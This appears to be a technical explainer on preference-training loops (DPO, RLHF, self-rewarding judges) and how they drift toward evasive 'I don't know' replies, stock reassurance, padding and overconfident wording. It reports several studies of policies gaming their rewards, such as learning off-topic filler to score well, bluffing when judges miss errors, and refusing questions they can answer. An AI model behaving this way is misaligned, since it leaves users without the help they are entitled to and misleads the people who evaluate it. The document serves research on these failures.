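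Under this scheme "I don't know" would presumably count as a wrong answer. It would lose to every correct response, which guards against collapse, but it would only tie with a confident mistake.

The example answers used for supervised fine-tuning can be unreliable too. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) had small models write the examples and pick the winners in comparisons, then used both to train models with 7 or 70 billion parameters. The tasks were maths problems, database queries and safe instruction-following. Fine-tuning on the flawed examples still produced models whose answers were better than the examples. DPO on the flawed comparisons then improved the models little or not at all.

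On the maths problems, DPO helped when a perfect judge picked the winners. With the unreliable judge, a small β let the policy overfit to wrong verdicts, while a large β kept it from changing enough to unlearn mistakes from the examples.

Ye and colleagues used the comparisons to repair the examples instead:

1. Split the examples in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the other half, where it can't have memorized the mistakes.
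3. Ask the judge to choose between the old and new answers, skipping any that are too similar, such as two solutions with the same final number.
4. Replace at most 15% of the examples, starting with the most confident verdicts.
5. Retrain from the original pretrained model, and repeat.

This beat DPO in all four settings tested. It also beat DPO when people supplied the examples and comparisons, limited to one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. The judge was still necessary, because replacing examples without it made the model worse.

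A wrong verdict does limited damage here because it adds one bad answer to the examples and doesn't give the policy a score to keep increasing. But a judge that consistently favoured "I don't know" would fill the examples with that answer. Ye and colleagues didn't test that kind of bias, or reinforcement learning with a separate preference model.

### How far apart the two answers should be

When developers score many answers to each prompt, they usually pair the best with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared this with other pairings. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote 200 answers to each prompt, and a separate preference model scored them. The researchers then chose seven answers per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, the one nearest the average score, and those one and two standard deviations above and below it. They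 ran DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings.

The best results usually came from pairing the answers two standard deviations above and below the average. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing an answer two deviations above average with one a single deviation above gave only 34.6%. The best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may also be bad in ways the policy would rarely repeat.

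For practical use, they recommend pairing the best of all the answers with the worst of five. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the worst of five would on average be only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so this pairing only roughly approximates the one that did best.

Other results differ on how wide the gap between the two responses should be. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports several cases in which DPO did better when trained on two random answers than on the best and worst of six. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), pairs whose scores differed by at least three points trained better models than pairs one or two points apart, probably because a judge's occasional errors are less likely to reverse a wide gap. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends narrow gaps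 because the DPO loss gives those pairs more weight.

Part of this disagreement is about which gap to measure. The last of these methods uses the gap implied by the policy's own probabilities, and the others use scores from a judge or preference model. A pair can have a wide gap in the judge's scores but a narrow one in the policy's probabilities if the policy hasn't yet learned the difference. Such a pair has a trustworthy label and a large effect on training.

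Probably no single gap is best for every dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) sets its target gap from the spread of gaps in the data. In a dataset where most gaps were small, setting the target too close to the largest gap sharply reduced performance and led to repetitive text. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the winning answer matters most, and that making the losing answer worse adds little once the contrast is sufficient.

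Choosing the best of many answers also magnifies a judge's mistakes. Suppose the policy outputs "I don't know" 1% of the time and the judge always ranks that answer first. It will be the winning answer for about 2% of prompts with two samples per prompt, and for about 87% with 200.

### Filtering

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20 to 30% of pairs in popular datasets, a preference model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Some of those labels must be wrong, though in other cases the preference model is wrong.

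*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. The method with the highest average scores used six public preference models and dropped a pair when more than half of them disagreed with its label. After DPO on the remaining pairs, the policy's average score rose on every dataset, from 6.32 to 8.48 on a safety dataset but only from 4.11 to 4.25 on UltraFeedback. Another preference model gave those scores, so the filter might partly have favored pairs consistent with that model's ratings. But GPT-4o also rated the new answers at least as good as the old ones 65 to 77% of the time.

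Reversing the suspect labels instead of dropping the pairs lowered the score on three of the four datasets. Reversing a correct label adds an error, whereas dropping the pair only loses a little data.

Filtering can also remove the few mixed pairs, which show how an empty answer compares with an informative one. If all six preference models scored polite evasions above informative answers, they would disagree with the correct labels on those pairs, and the filter would discard the pairs. In the earlier example, this would remove at most 198 of 10,000 pairs, too few to notice from the size of the dataset. To detect the loss, a developer would have to count the mixed pairs before and after filtering.

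## Why can "I don't know" win, and when has it been seen?

Pairs that compare an empty answer with an informative one matter because the empty answer fits every prompt. A good explanation of photosynthesis doesn't answer a question about tax law, so learning to write it helps only with similar questions, whereas "I don't know" is a polite and roughly relevant reply to both. The policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training that makes "I don't know" more likely on one prompt tends to make it more likely on the others, where it can win again.

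"I don't know" also gives a judge very little to object to. Suppose each sentence of an ordinary answer has a 3% chance of containing something false, offensive or dangerous. A ten-sentence answer then has no such fault 74% of the time, and a thirty-sentence answer only 40% of the time. "I don't know" almost never has one. If the judge considers only faults, extra sentences add risk without any benefit.

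### How a rare reply takes over

Suppose, for illustration, that the policy replies "I don't know" 2% of the time on every prompt, and the preference model scores that reply 1 point above everything else the policy writes. This is a fairly mild preference, since a 1-point lead means the reply wins 73% of its comparisons with other replies.

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of "I don't know" by exp(1/β). If its share starts at 2%, it rises to 5% with β = 1 and to 99.8% with β = 0.1.

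A strong penalty only delays this if developers run the loop in rounds and use each round's policy as the reference model for the next. With β = 1 and a constant lead of 1 point, the shares are:

| Round | Share of "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| Start | 2% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 8 | 98% |

Each round multiplies the odds by 2.7, so ten rounds with β = 1 end at the same policy as one round with β = 0.1. Each round penalizes distance only from the previous round's policy, not from the original one.

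Even with a fixed reference model, the penalty for complete collapse is limited. The reference model already gives this reply one time in 50, so the penalty for always giving it is β × ln 50, or 3.9β. With β = 0.1 that is 0.39 points, much less than the reply's lead. If the reference model had a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of writing a particular essay, the penalty for always writing that essay would be 23 points. A policy can improve its essays without settling on a single one, but if it does settle on one output, a short stock reply carries close to the smallest penalty.

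The takeover depends on nothing else scoring higher. Suppose one answer in ten scores half a point above "I don't know". With β = 0.1, the best policy then says "I don't know" only about 0.1% of the time and writes good answers almost always. A weak KL penalty only moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, so it isn't what causes the collapse. The good answers also have to be common enough for training to find. If only one answer in a million were that good, "I don't know" would still make up 99% of replies.

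### The good-for-humanity experiment

Kundu and colleagues saw a policy become evasive when its preference model was trained only on AI comparisons. They wanted to know whether one broad idea, doing what is best for humanity, could replace a list of specific rules. They wrote nine principles based on it, including "Which response from the AI assistant is less existentially risky for the human race?" Several others are about risk or harm, and some are about whether the AI puts humanity's interests above its own, but none addresses whether the response answers the question.

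The researchers used a pretrained model to write 97,706 prompts, many of them about an AI's wishes or intentions, such as "Would you describe yourself as ambitious?" The same small assistant as in their experiments on specific traits wrote pairs of answers, and the same pretrained judge compared them, this time using one of the nine principles. The researchers trained a preference model on these verdicts, with no human labels. They then took a 175-billion-parameter policy that had already had 250 steps of reinforcement learning on human judgments of helpfulness, and trained it for 500 more steps to raise its score from the new preference model.

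To show what happened, they asked the policy at several stages whether it would choose immortality or limitless power.

| Steps of training on AI feedback | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chose immortality and called both options "incredibly attractive" |
| 100 | Still chose immortality, but warned that limitless power could be dangerous and added that there was no right answer |
| 250 | Declined to answer questions about preferences between hypothetical scenarios |
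| 400 | Declined again and suggested consulting family, doctors, lawyers or counselors |
| 500 | Said it was not designed to advise on complex ethical questions and offered mental health resources |

As training went on, many of the policy's replies began with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". Kundu and colleagues write that it seemed to perform best around step 250 and then became "somewhat evasive". At step 250, its reply about immortality was already evasive, but it still answered the question about being invisible in a high school. It mentioned the danger of invading people's privacy and recommended using the power to help others. By step 400 it declined that question too.

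These step numbers count from the start of training on AI feedback, so step 250 is the policy's 500th step of reinforcement learning overall. The paper uses both counts, and a footnote and an appendix contradict each other about which one applies to one of its graphs. But according to the discussion of the crowdworkers' ratings, the policy remained reasonably competent up to 250 steps of AI feedback, which fits the sample replies.

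Two measures of harm gave opposite results. The researchers trained three policies from the same starting point and scored them with a model that estimates how harmful an answer is. This policy scored as the most harmless, and its score kept improving throughout training. Crowdworkers who compared the policies in conversation found it less and less helpful. After 250 steps they judged it as harmless as a policy trained with the usual Constitutional AI principles, but by step 500 the harmlessness score they gave it was lower, because they had been told to mark down evasive answers.

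For another of the three policies, Kundu and colleagues added 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness to the preference model's data, one for each AI comparison. This policy did not become evasive. It became more helpful and more harmless during training. By the end, it was as helpful as the policy trained with the usual principles and nearly as harmless.

Both policies trained on the same prompts, half of them ordinary requests for help, so including these requests in reinforcement learning wasn't enough to prevent the collapse. Answers in which the assistant said it had no wishes of its own probably won often in the AI comparisons. A preference model trained on those comparisons could easily learn to favor "I am not designed to answer" on unrelated questions too.

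Kundu and colleagues hypothesize that the missing helpfulness comparisons were the main cause of the evasiveness. The contrast between the two policies supports this, but their training data also differed in other ways. Because the human labels were plain wins and losses, the researchers converted the AI's soft labels to hard ones in the mixed dataset. That probably didn't prevent the evasiveness, since hard labels tend to make policies more extreme. The mixed dataset was also twice as large, and the researchers didn't test whether another 97,706 AI comparisons would have helped.

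Even with the added comparisons, the policy still avoided some topics. When the researchers asked whether they would make statements such as "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", both good-for-humanity policies answered "No" to nearly all of them, whichever view the statement expressed. Their longer replies stated that they didn't give opinions on such topics. Some developers would want this from an assistant, but the policies were still giving the same answer to many different questions.

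### When the judge looks for errors

A judge that checks accuracy has a basis for ranking a right answer above "I don't know", so whether the policy does better by answering again depends on how likely its answer is to be right.

Suppose a right answer beats "I don't know" 80% of the time, and "I don't know" beats a wrong answer 95% of the time. In Bradley-Terry scores, a right answer is then *b* = 1.39 points above "I don't know", and a wrong one is *c* = 2.94 points below it. The earlier threshold, *c*/(*b* + *c*), is therefore 68%, and answering gives a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the probability *p* of being right is above that. A policy with a 60% chance of being right would score better on average by saying "I don't know", even though many users would prefer its best guess.

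The 68% threshold assumes that the preference model can tell right answers from wrong ones. If it instead gives every answer to a certain kind of question the same score, it learns only how often those answers beat "I don't know" overall, which is 0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). This passes 50% when *p* is 60%. The threshold is lower because a win rate can't fall below zero, so averaging win rates understates how much worse a wrong answer is than "I don't know".

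The threshold drops much further if the judge misses some wrong answers and those do as well against "I don't know" as right answers.

| Share of errors the judge spots | How often "I don't know" beats a wrong answer | Confidence needed for answering to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 68% |
| 75% | 76% | 46% |
| 50% | 58% | 18% |
| 40% or less | 50% or less | None |

If the judge spots 40% of errors or fewer, bluffing beats "I don't know". Training then favours a confident answer to every question, including those the policy can only guess at.

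This is a particular danger in a self-preference loop because the judge shares the policy's knowledge gaps, so it is least able to spot errors on the questions where the policy should say "I don't know". The same loop could therefore teach the policy to say "I don't know" too often when a request sounds risky and too rarely when it asks about an obscure fact.

### Preferences from the model's own confidence

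A model's errors can show up as inconsistencies between its answers, because a model that has guessed a date may well guess a different one when asked again. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used this inconsistency in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* to rank answers without asking a judge which was more accurate. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and scored each biography in four steps.

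1. GPT-3.5 split the biography into separate claims and turned each into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
2. Llama-1 answered each question 20 times.
3. Software grouped the matching answers. The share in the largest group was the model's confidence, so 18 matching answers out of 20 gave 0.9.
4. The biography's score was its average confidence over all the claims.

In each pair, the biography with the higher score won. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and Tian and colleagues used up to 13,320 pairs in all for DPO. They did the same with questions about medical conditions and with two versions of Llama 2, though the confidence scores always came from Llama-1. The table gives the average number of facts per answer before and after training.

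| Model and task | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 2.9 |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 10.8 → 12.3 | 6.3 → 6.9 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 |
| Llama-2, medical questions | 11.8 → 11.4 | 6.8 → 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 19.0 → 20.9 | 6.4 → 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat, medical questions | 9.6 → 10.3 | 5.5 → 5.7 |

Llama-1's biographies lost the most detail. Training cut their facts by about half, removing about three correct facts along with nine wrong ones. Many readers would accept that trade. But when Tian and colleagues picked the winners by checking claims against Wikipedia instead of using the model's confidence, Llama-1's biographies gained a correct fact on average and still had only 3.8 wrong ones. A model is often unsure of facts that are true, and training on its confidence discourages it from including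 them.

Training didn't always reduce detail. Llama-2-Chat gave more correct facts on both tasks after training, and Llama-1 gave more facts, both correct and incorrect, on medical questions.

These results show nothing like a collapse, even though a biography with three safe facts can outscore one with thirty facts, most of them safe. The choice of candidates probably explains why. Tian and colleagues report that the sampled answers were consistently informative, so an empty answer had few if any chances to win a comparison, and DPO trained only on fixed pairs of those answers.

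### Shorter, off-topic and withheld answers

Reinforcement learning lets the policy try answers that no fixed dataset contains. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used it in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to train a model to give accurate long answers. Their checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. They avoided relying on a language model's own judgment of accuracy because even the best models struggled to check long answers reliably.

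When the reward was only the share of claims that were correct, the policy learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with one correct claim scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty correct claims, but it is far easier to get right. At 95% accuracy per claim, all fifty would be correct only about 8% of the time.

Also rewarding the number of correct facts led to a different shortcut. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that specific details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. This reply is close to "I don't know" followed by facts that don't answer the question, yet it scored well for both accuracy and detail.

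Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded three things. If an answer makes *T* claims and *F* of them are correct, it receives *F*/(*T* + 1) for accuracy and a weighted log(1 + *F*) for detail. It also gets a bonus if the starting model, acting as judge, prefers it to a reference answer. "I don't know" makes no claims, so it gets nothing for accuracy or detail. On six benchmarks, the share of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, while the answers contained 23% more correct facts. A judge also preferred them to the starting model's answers more than half the time. Shorter answers therefore result from what the reward leaves out, and factuality training can avoid them.

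A model trained with DPO on a fixed dataset can learn the same shortcut. Removing false statements makes an answer shorter, so the more accurate answer in a pair is often the shorter one, and the model can learn to favour short answers regardless of accuracy. To counter this, Chen and colleagues paired only answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

A reward can also lead a policy to withhold an answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer or for admitting uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer, so a policy that always said "I don't know" would earn the maximum reward. In practice, Qwen3-8B went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% in GPQA, a test of advanced science. It abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and with a moderate KL penalty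 it kept its original accuracy.

The KL penalty matters here because abstaining earns almost no more reward than answering when the policy is nearly certain. Suppose the policy starts by saying "I don't know" 2% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones on a given question. With β = 0.1, the best policy abstains about 2% of the time if its answers would be right 99% of the time, and 75% of the time if they would be right half the time. With β = 0.01, it would abstain 99.8% of the time even on questions where its answers are right 90% of the time.

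Developers can also change the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward can reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

In the takeover example, the policy collapses because "I don't know" has the highest score. A policy can also collapse when answering would score higher on many of the questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with trivia questions in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They gave a point for each right answer, subtracted a fixed penalty for each wrong one, and gave zero for abstaining. They also chose a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. The policy had to start each reply with one of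 two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", and refusing ended the reply.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 other questions of the kind it answered well. In all three runs, the median probability that it would try to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time.

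The hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. This is direct evidence that a reply fitting every prompt is dangerous. Refusing was worthwhile on the hard questions, and the model learned to do it generally because its parameters were shared across prompts. Che and colleagues also show mathematically that a policy with separate parameters for each prompt would not collapse this way.

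The KL penalty didn't restore the answers because its pull toward answering fades as the policy stops answering. The formula for the best policy doesn't show this effect. If the policy answers with probability *s*, the reward and KL gradients for that decision both contain the factor *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when *s* is 0.5 but only 0.00002 when *s* is 0.00002. In the collapsed model, the researchers measured a reward gradient of zero and a KL gradient below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control run at the same step, the reward gradient was 108.

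The collapse can look like progress during training because the average reward rises. A policy that answers every question starts with a negative average reward, which rises toward zero as the policy says "I don't know" more often.

A larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed by step 10. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering was back at 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so it still refused many of the questions. This was a single run, and the smaller model never recovered during training.

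Che and colleagues used known answers instead of a judge, so their runs don't show that a Bradley-Terry loop would collapse as fast. But a preference model that scores wrong answers far below "I don't know" also penalizes errors. For instance, the scores behind the 68% threshold are equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 2.1 for a wrong one. The bigger uncertainty is whether the result holds for refusals that the model writes freely, because Che and colleagues tested only refusals made as a single choice at the first token.

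### How often full collapse has been documented

Che and colleagues documented a near-total collapse, but they had chosen training questions on which answering lost more reward than it gained overall. They note that methods such as the one in *TIAR* (2026), where a wrong answer loses as much reward as a right one gains, have reduced errors without excessive refusal. They suggest that answering may have gained reward on average in those methods' training data. Even so, some developers now plan for the problem. The training method for search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers the reward for refusing whenever the model refuses more often than expected.

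The good-for-humanity policy is the closest documented case for preference models trained on AI comparisons. It was one run, and the policy's replies began with stock openings but then still varied with the question. A self-preference loop that ends up answering nearly everything with a bare "I don't know" appears to be a prediction from the arithmetic, with no published example.

The published record probably understates how often training goes wrong this way, because researchers tend to stop or discard a run once its answers become useless. Kundu and colleagues, for example, tested their policy's stated attitudes using the version from step 250 because the step-500 version was overtrained. A developer whose policy stopped answering after ten steps would most likely change the scoring and start again, and would have little reason to publish the failure.

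## What other uninformative answers do these loops produce?

"I don't know" can become the policy's default answer because it fits almost any prompt and gives a judge little to object to. Comforting phrases, extra paragraphs and a confident tone also fit almost any prompt, but they can accompany a real answer, so rewarding the policy for answering doesn't remove them.

### Stock reassurance

When Bai and colleagues trained their Constitutional AI policies for too long, many replies to provocative prompts included phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In one example, a user asked whether white people are superior to other races. The policy answered no and explained why racism is harmful, then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offered to listen if the user wanted to talk. The reassurance and the offer would suit someone in distress, but nothing in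 the question suggests that the user was.

A slight preference for reassurance in a Bradley-Terry preference model can make reassurance a habit. If reassurance adds 0.41 points to any reply, a reply with it beats the same reply without it 60% of the time. A policy that starts by reassuring users in 5% of its replies should do so in 75% of them after training with β = 0.1. The quality of the rest of the reply doesn't affect this calculation, because both versions share it.

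Other over-trained replies were too harsh on the user. Bai and colleagues treat both faults as cases of Goodhart's law, in which a score stops measuring quality once a model is trained hard enough to raise it. They don't report how often either fault occurred.

### Longer answers

In the self-rewarding experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the average answer to AlpacaEval prompts grew by 42% in the first round of self-training and by another 64% in the second. The win rate also rose, but the model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 35.5 to 31.9 over the same two rounds, so the extra text probably didn't reflect greater knowledge. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts had little to do with such tests, but leave open whether the model was exploiting its own judge.

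Even a slight preference for length in the judge can cause growth like this. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 characters, and each extra 100 characters adds 0.1 points to the score. An answer 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one wins 52.5% of the time. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy lengthens the average answer by the score per character times the variance, divided by β. With β = 0.1, the increase is 0.001 × 90,000 / 0.1, or 900 characters. If developers use the result as the next reference model, the next round adds another 900.

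*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the growth in answer length to the judge's preference for longer answers and tests a correction. The researchers applied a version of the self-rewarding method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each one 11 times. For the winner, they chose the shortest answer whose average grade was within a set tolerance of the highest. For the loser, they chose the longest answer within the same tolerance of the lowest. If the average grades run from 2 to 5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, the winner is the shortest answer with a grade of at least 4.7, and the loser is the longest with a grade of at most 2.3.

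The table compares three tolerances in the fourth round of self-rewarding training. All three runs started from the same model, whose answers averaged 1,967 characters.

| Tolerance | Average length in characters | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| 10% | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| 30% | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

Longer answers won more often, but the advantage disappeared after the correction for length. The researchers call the uncorrected growth a "length explosion", although in this comparison a round without the tolerance lengthened answers by only 5%. Yuan and colleagues' figures are better evidence of rapid growth.

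A model can also improve without writing much longer answers. Four rounds with the tolerance and an added step that trains the judge raised the length-corrected win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters.

Judges may rely on length most when an answer gives them little else to grade. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalized AI answers, reports a correlation of 0.60 between length and grade when the model had no background information, and close to zero when it had relevant facts. Most of the 192 refusals in the study received grades near the bottom of the scale, but 18 scored at least 2, including six that scored at least 3. Wordy refusals did better than short ones, and the judges gave credit for questions such as "Are you asking about X or Y?" The researchers did not train a policy on these grades, but a policy trained on them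 might learn to replace "I don't know" with a paragraph that contains no more information.

### Confident wording

These loops can also make answers less informative by making them sound too confident. Suppose a policy adds "probably" to 90% of its guesses and never to facts it is sure of. A judge that can't check the guesses might prefer the version without "probably" 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then keeps the word in only 13% of its guesses. Its answers make the same claims, but the reader can no longer tell most of its guesses from the facts it is sure of.

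Some developers now try to prevent this by instructing the judge. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) includes a judge prompt with instructions not to reward confident wording, length, headings or the number of examples by themselves, and not to penalize a short answer that fully meets the criterion. Such instructions can remove a bias toward style, but they can't give the judge the knowledge to recognize a confident mistake.

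### Repeated pleasantries in a small model

Sometimes the uninformative text repeats itself. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, replicated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than the 52-billion-parameter one Anthropic had used. In one output, the trained model kept repeating the end of a conversation, thanking the user for using the chatbot, offering further help and wishing them a great day, with a smiley after most of the lines.

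Zhang fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 conversations with revised answers, then ran DPO on about 5,000 comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge.

The procedure made the model safer. Harmful prompts succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 71% for a version trained only to follow instructions. But the model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28.

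Zhang blames the repetition on the supervised data. Many of the revised answers ended in strings of repeated emojis, and the model apparently learned from these to repeat whole sentences. This is plausible, but Zhang didn't test it by retraining the model on cleaned data, and doesn't report how often the repetition occurred. Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but testing a single model size can't establish that. The original procedure also differed in other ways, including its use of reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

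If Zhang is right about the emojis, the judge didn't cause the repetition. This also wasn't a pure self-preference loop, because GPT-4o was the judge. Still, in one example GPT-4o, a capable judge, chose an evasive answer over one that engaged with the question. The user had asked about the most effective bank robbers. One answer explained that bank robbery is a serious crime with severe consequences, while the other declined because the question would take "an immense amount of research". GPT-4o chose the second as less harmful, even though the excuse has nothing to do with harm.

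### Probability that moves to a third answer

DPO can also make an answer more common even if no judge has ever chosen it. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two compared answers' probabilities, so both probabilities can fall together. Suppose each answer starts at 40%, and training lowers the preferred one to 10% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss improves because the ratio has risen from 1 to 10, but the share of the policy's output that goes to answers outside the comparison has grown from 20% to 89%.

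Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for a fall in the preferred answer's probability, and explain where that probability goes. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, or list of numbers, and has another vector for each possible next token. It scores a token by taking the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. When DPO trains the model to prefer one token to another, it moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the scores of other tokens whose vectors point in that direction, so probability can move to them.

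An example with two numbers per token shows how the gain in probability can go to a word with the opposite meaning. The first number measures how negative a word is and the second how plain it is, so "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector along (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). This direction points away from negative words and toward "Yes", because "Never" is more negative than "No".

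| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | +3 | 5% | 76% |

"No" now leads "Never" by more than before, as the training intended, but the model usually says "Yes".

Razin and colleagues saw this happen in real models. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-token reply to statements it could agree or disagree with, then ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts and averaged the largest fall in the preferred reply's probability from each run.

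| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred reply | Other replies that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row shows that displacement can be harmless. The preferred token nearly vanished, but its replacements meant the same thing.

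Researchers used DPO with the sole aim of making models refuse unsafe requests, but the models refused less often afterward. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. When both answers refused or both complied, a preference model picked the winner. Both answers were refusals in more than 70% of pairs. The training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on requests the models hadn't trained on.

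The similarity of the two answers was the main cause. To measure it, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over each answer, giving *H*⁺ for the preferred answer and *H*⁻ for the rejected one, and calculate

*H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − *H*⁺ · *H*⁺

Training on groups of 512 ordinary comparisons reduced the preferred answers' probability more when the groups had higher values, in exactly the predicted order. The number of characters that differed between the answers didn't predict the loss. In the refusal experiment, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted values raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

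In a self-preference loop, one policy writes both answers in each pair, so many pairs will contain similar answers. If a judge compares two good explanations that differ only in phrasing, DPO could make both less likely, and a stock reply could become more likely without appearing in any comparison. None of these experiments tested that. The refusal results also suggest that comparing two evasive answers might make a policy less evasive. The outcome depends on the model's internal vectors as well as the judge's verdicts, so developers can't easily predict it from the comparisons alone.

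### Selection over many rounds

Displacement can happen within a single round of training. Over many rounds, selection alone can make a policy's answers more alike. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that train on selected outputs of earlier models. The developer (the "Owner") selects outputs to train the next model. Users (the "Public") then decide which of that model's outputs to share and keep, and those outputs join the data for later rounds.

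Each side draws a pool of *K* outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(*r*), where *r* is its own score for the output. With a pool of two, this is the Bradley-Terry model. One selection multiplies an output's share by the average, over random rivals, of

*K* exp(*r*) / (exp(*r*) + the sum of exp(*r*) for the *K* − 1 rivals)

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs belong to a type that scores 1 point higher than all the others, and one curator selects from pools of two. The share of that type grows by 45% in the first round, passes 50% in the tenth and reaches 99% in the eighteenth.

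What survives in the long run depends on which outputs each side scores highest.

| Top-scoring outputs of Owner and Public | What survives |
|---|---|
| The same | The shared favourites, in their original proportions |
| Partly the same | Only outputs that are favourites of both |
| Entirely different | The Owner's favourites, narrowed to those the Public likes best |

Falahati and colleagues call the first outcome a consensus trap, because full agreement removes everything except the shared favourites. If there is only one favourite, the model ends up producing nothing else. They also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no such process can simultaneously preserve both sides' separate favourites, give the sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point.

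A self-preference loop with a fixed judge resembles the first case, since the same scores decide every selection. The theory doesn't imply that the surviving answers will be uninformative. If many good answers tie for the top score, the variety among them survives, but the loop collapses to "I don't know" if that answer alone has the top score.

These results assume that scores never change, that each new model reproduces the selected outputs exactly, and that the amount of generated data eventually far exceeds the amount of original data. The first assumption fails if the judge is trained along with the policy, and a KL penalty to a fixed reference model would slow or stop the narrowing.

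The two experiments mainly test the formulas. In one, the outputs were points on a plane, and each side preferred the points inside a circle. After 100 rounds, the points had gathered where the theory predicts. In the other, GPT-2 wrote short texts, and each side scored only their word count. When both sides wanted exactly four words, the average reached four within ten rounds. When their preferred ranges didn't overlap, the texts settled at around four words. The paper's setup description gives the Owner's range as one to three words, which would put this result outside the range and contradict the theory, but a figure caption gives three to four, which would fit. Neither experiment used an AI judge or measured whether the text became less informative.

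### How sampling changes later rounds

Developers often use the latest policy both to write new answers and as the next reference model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, calculate what these two choices do over many rounds. They mainly study Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that works with win rates directly. Its best policy is

π(*y*) = ref(*y*) × exp(*w*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

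where *w*(*y*) is the answer's average win rate against the sampled answers. (The paper's own β is the inverse of the one in this formula.)

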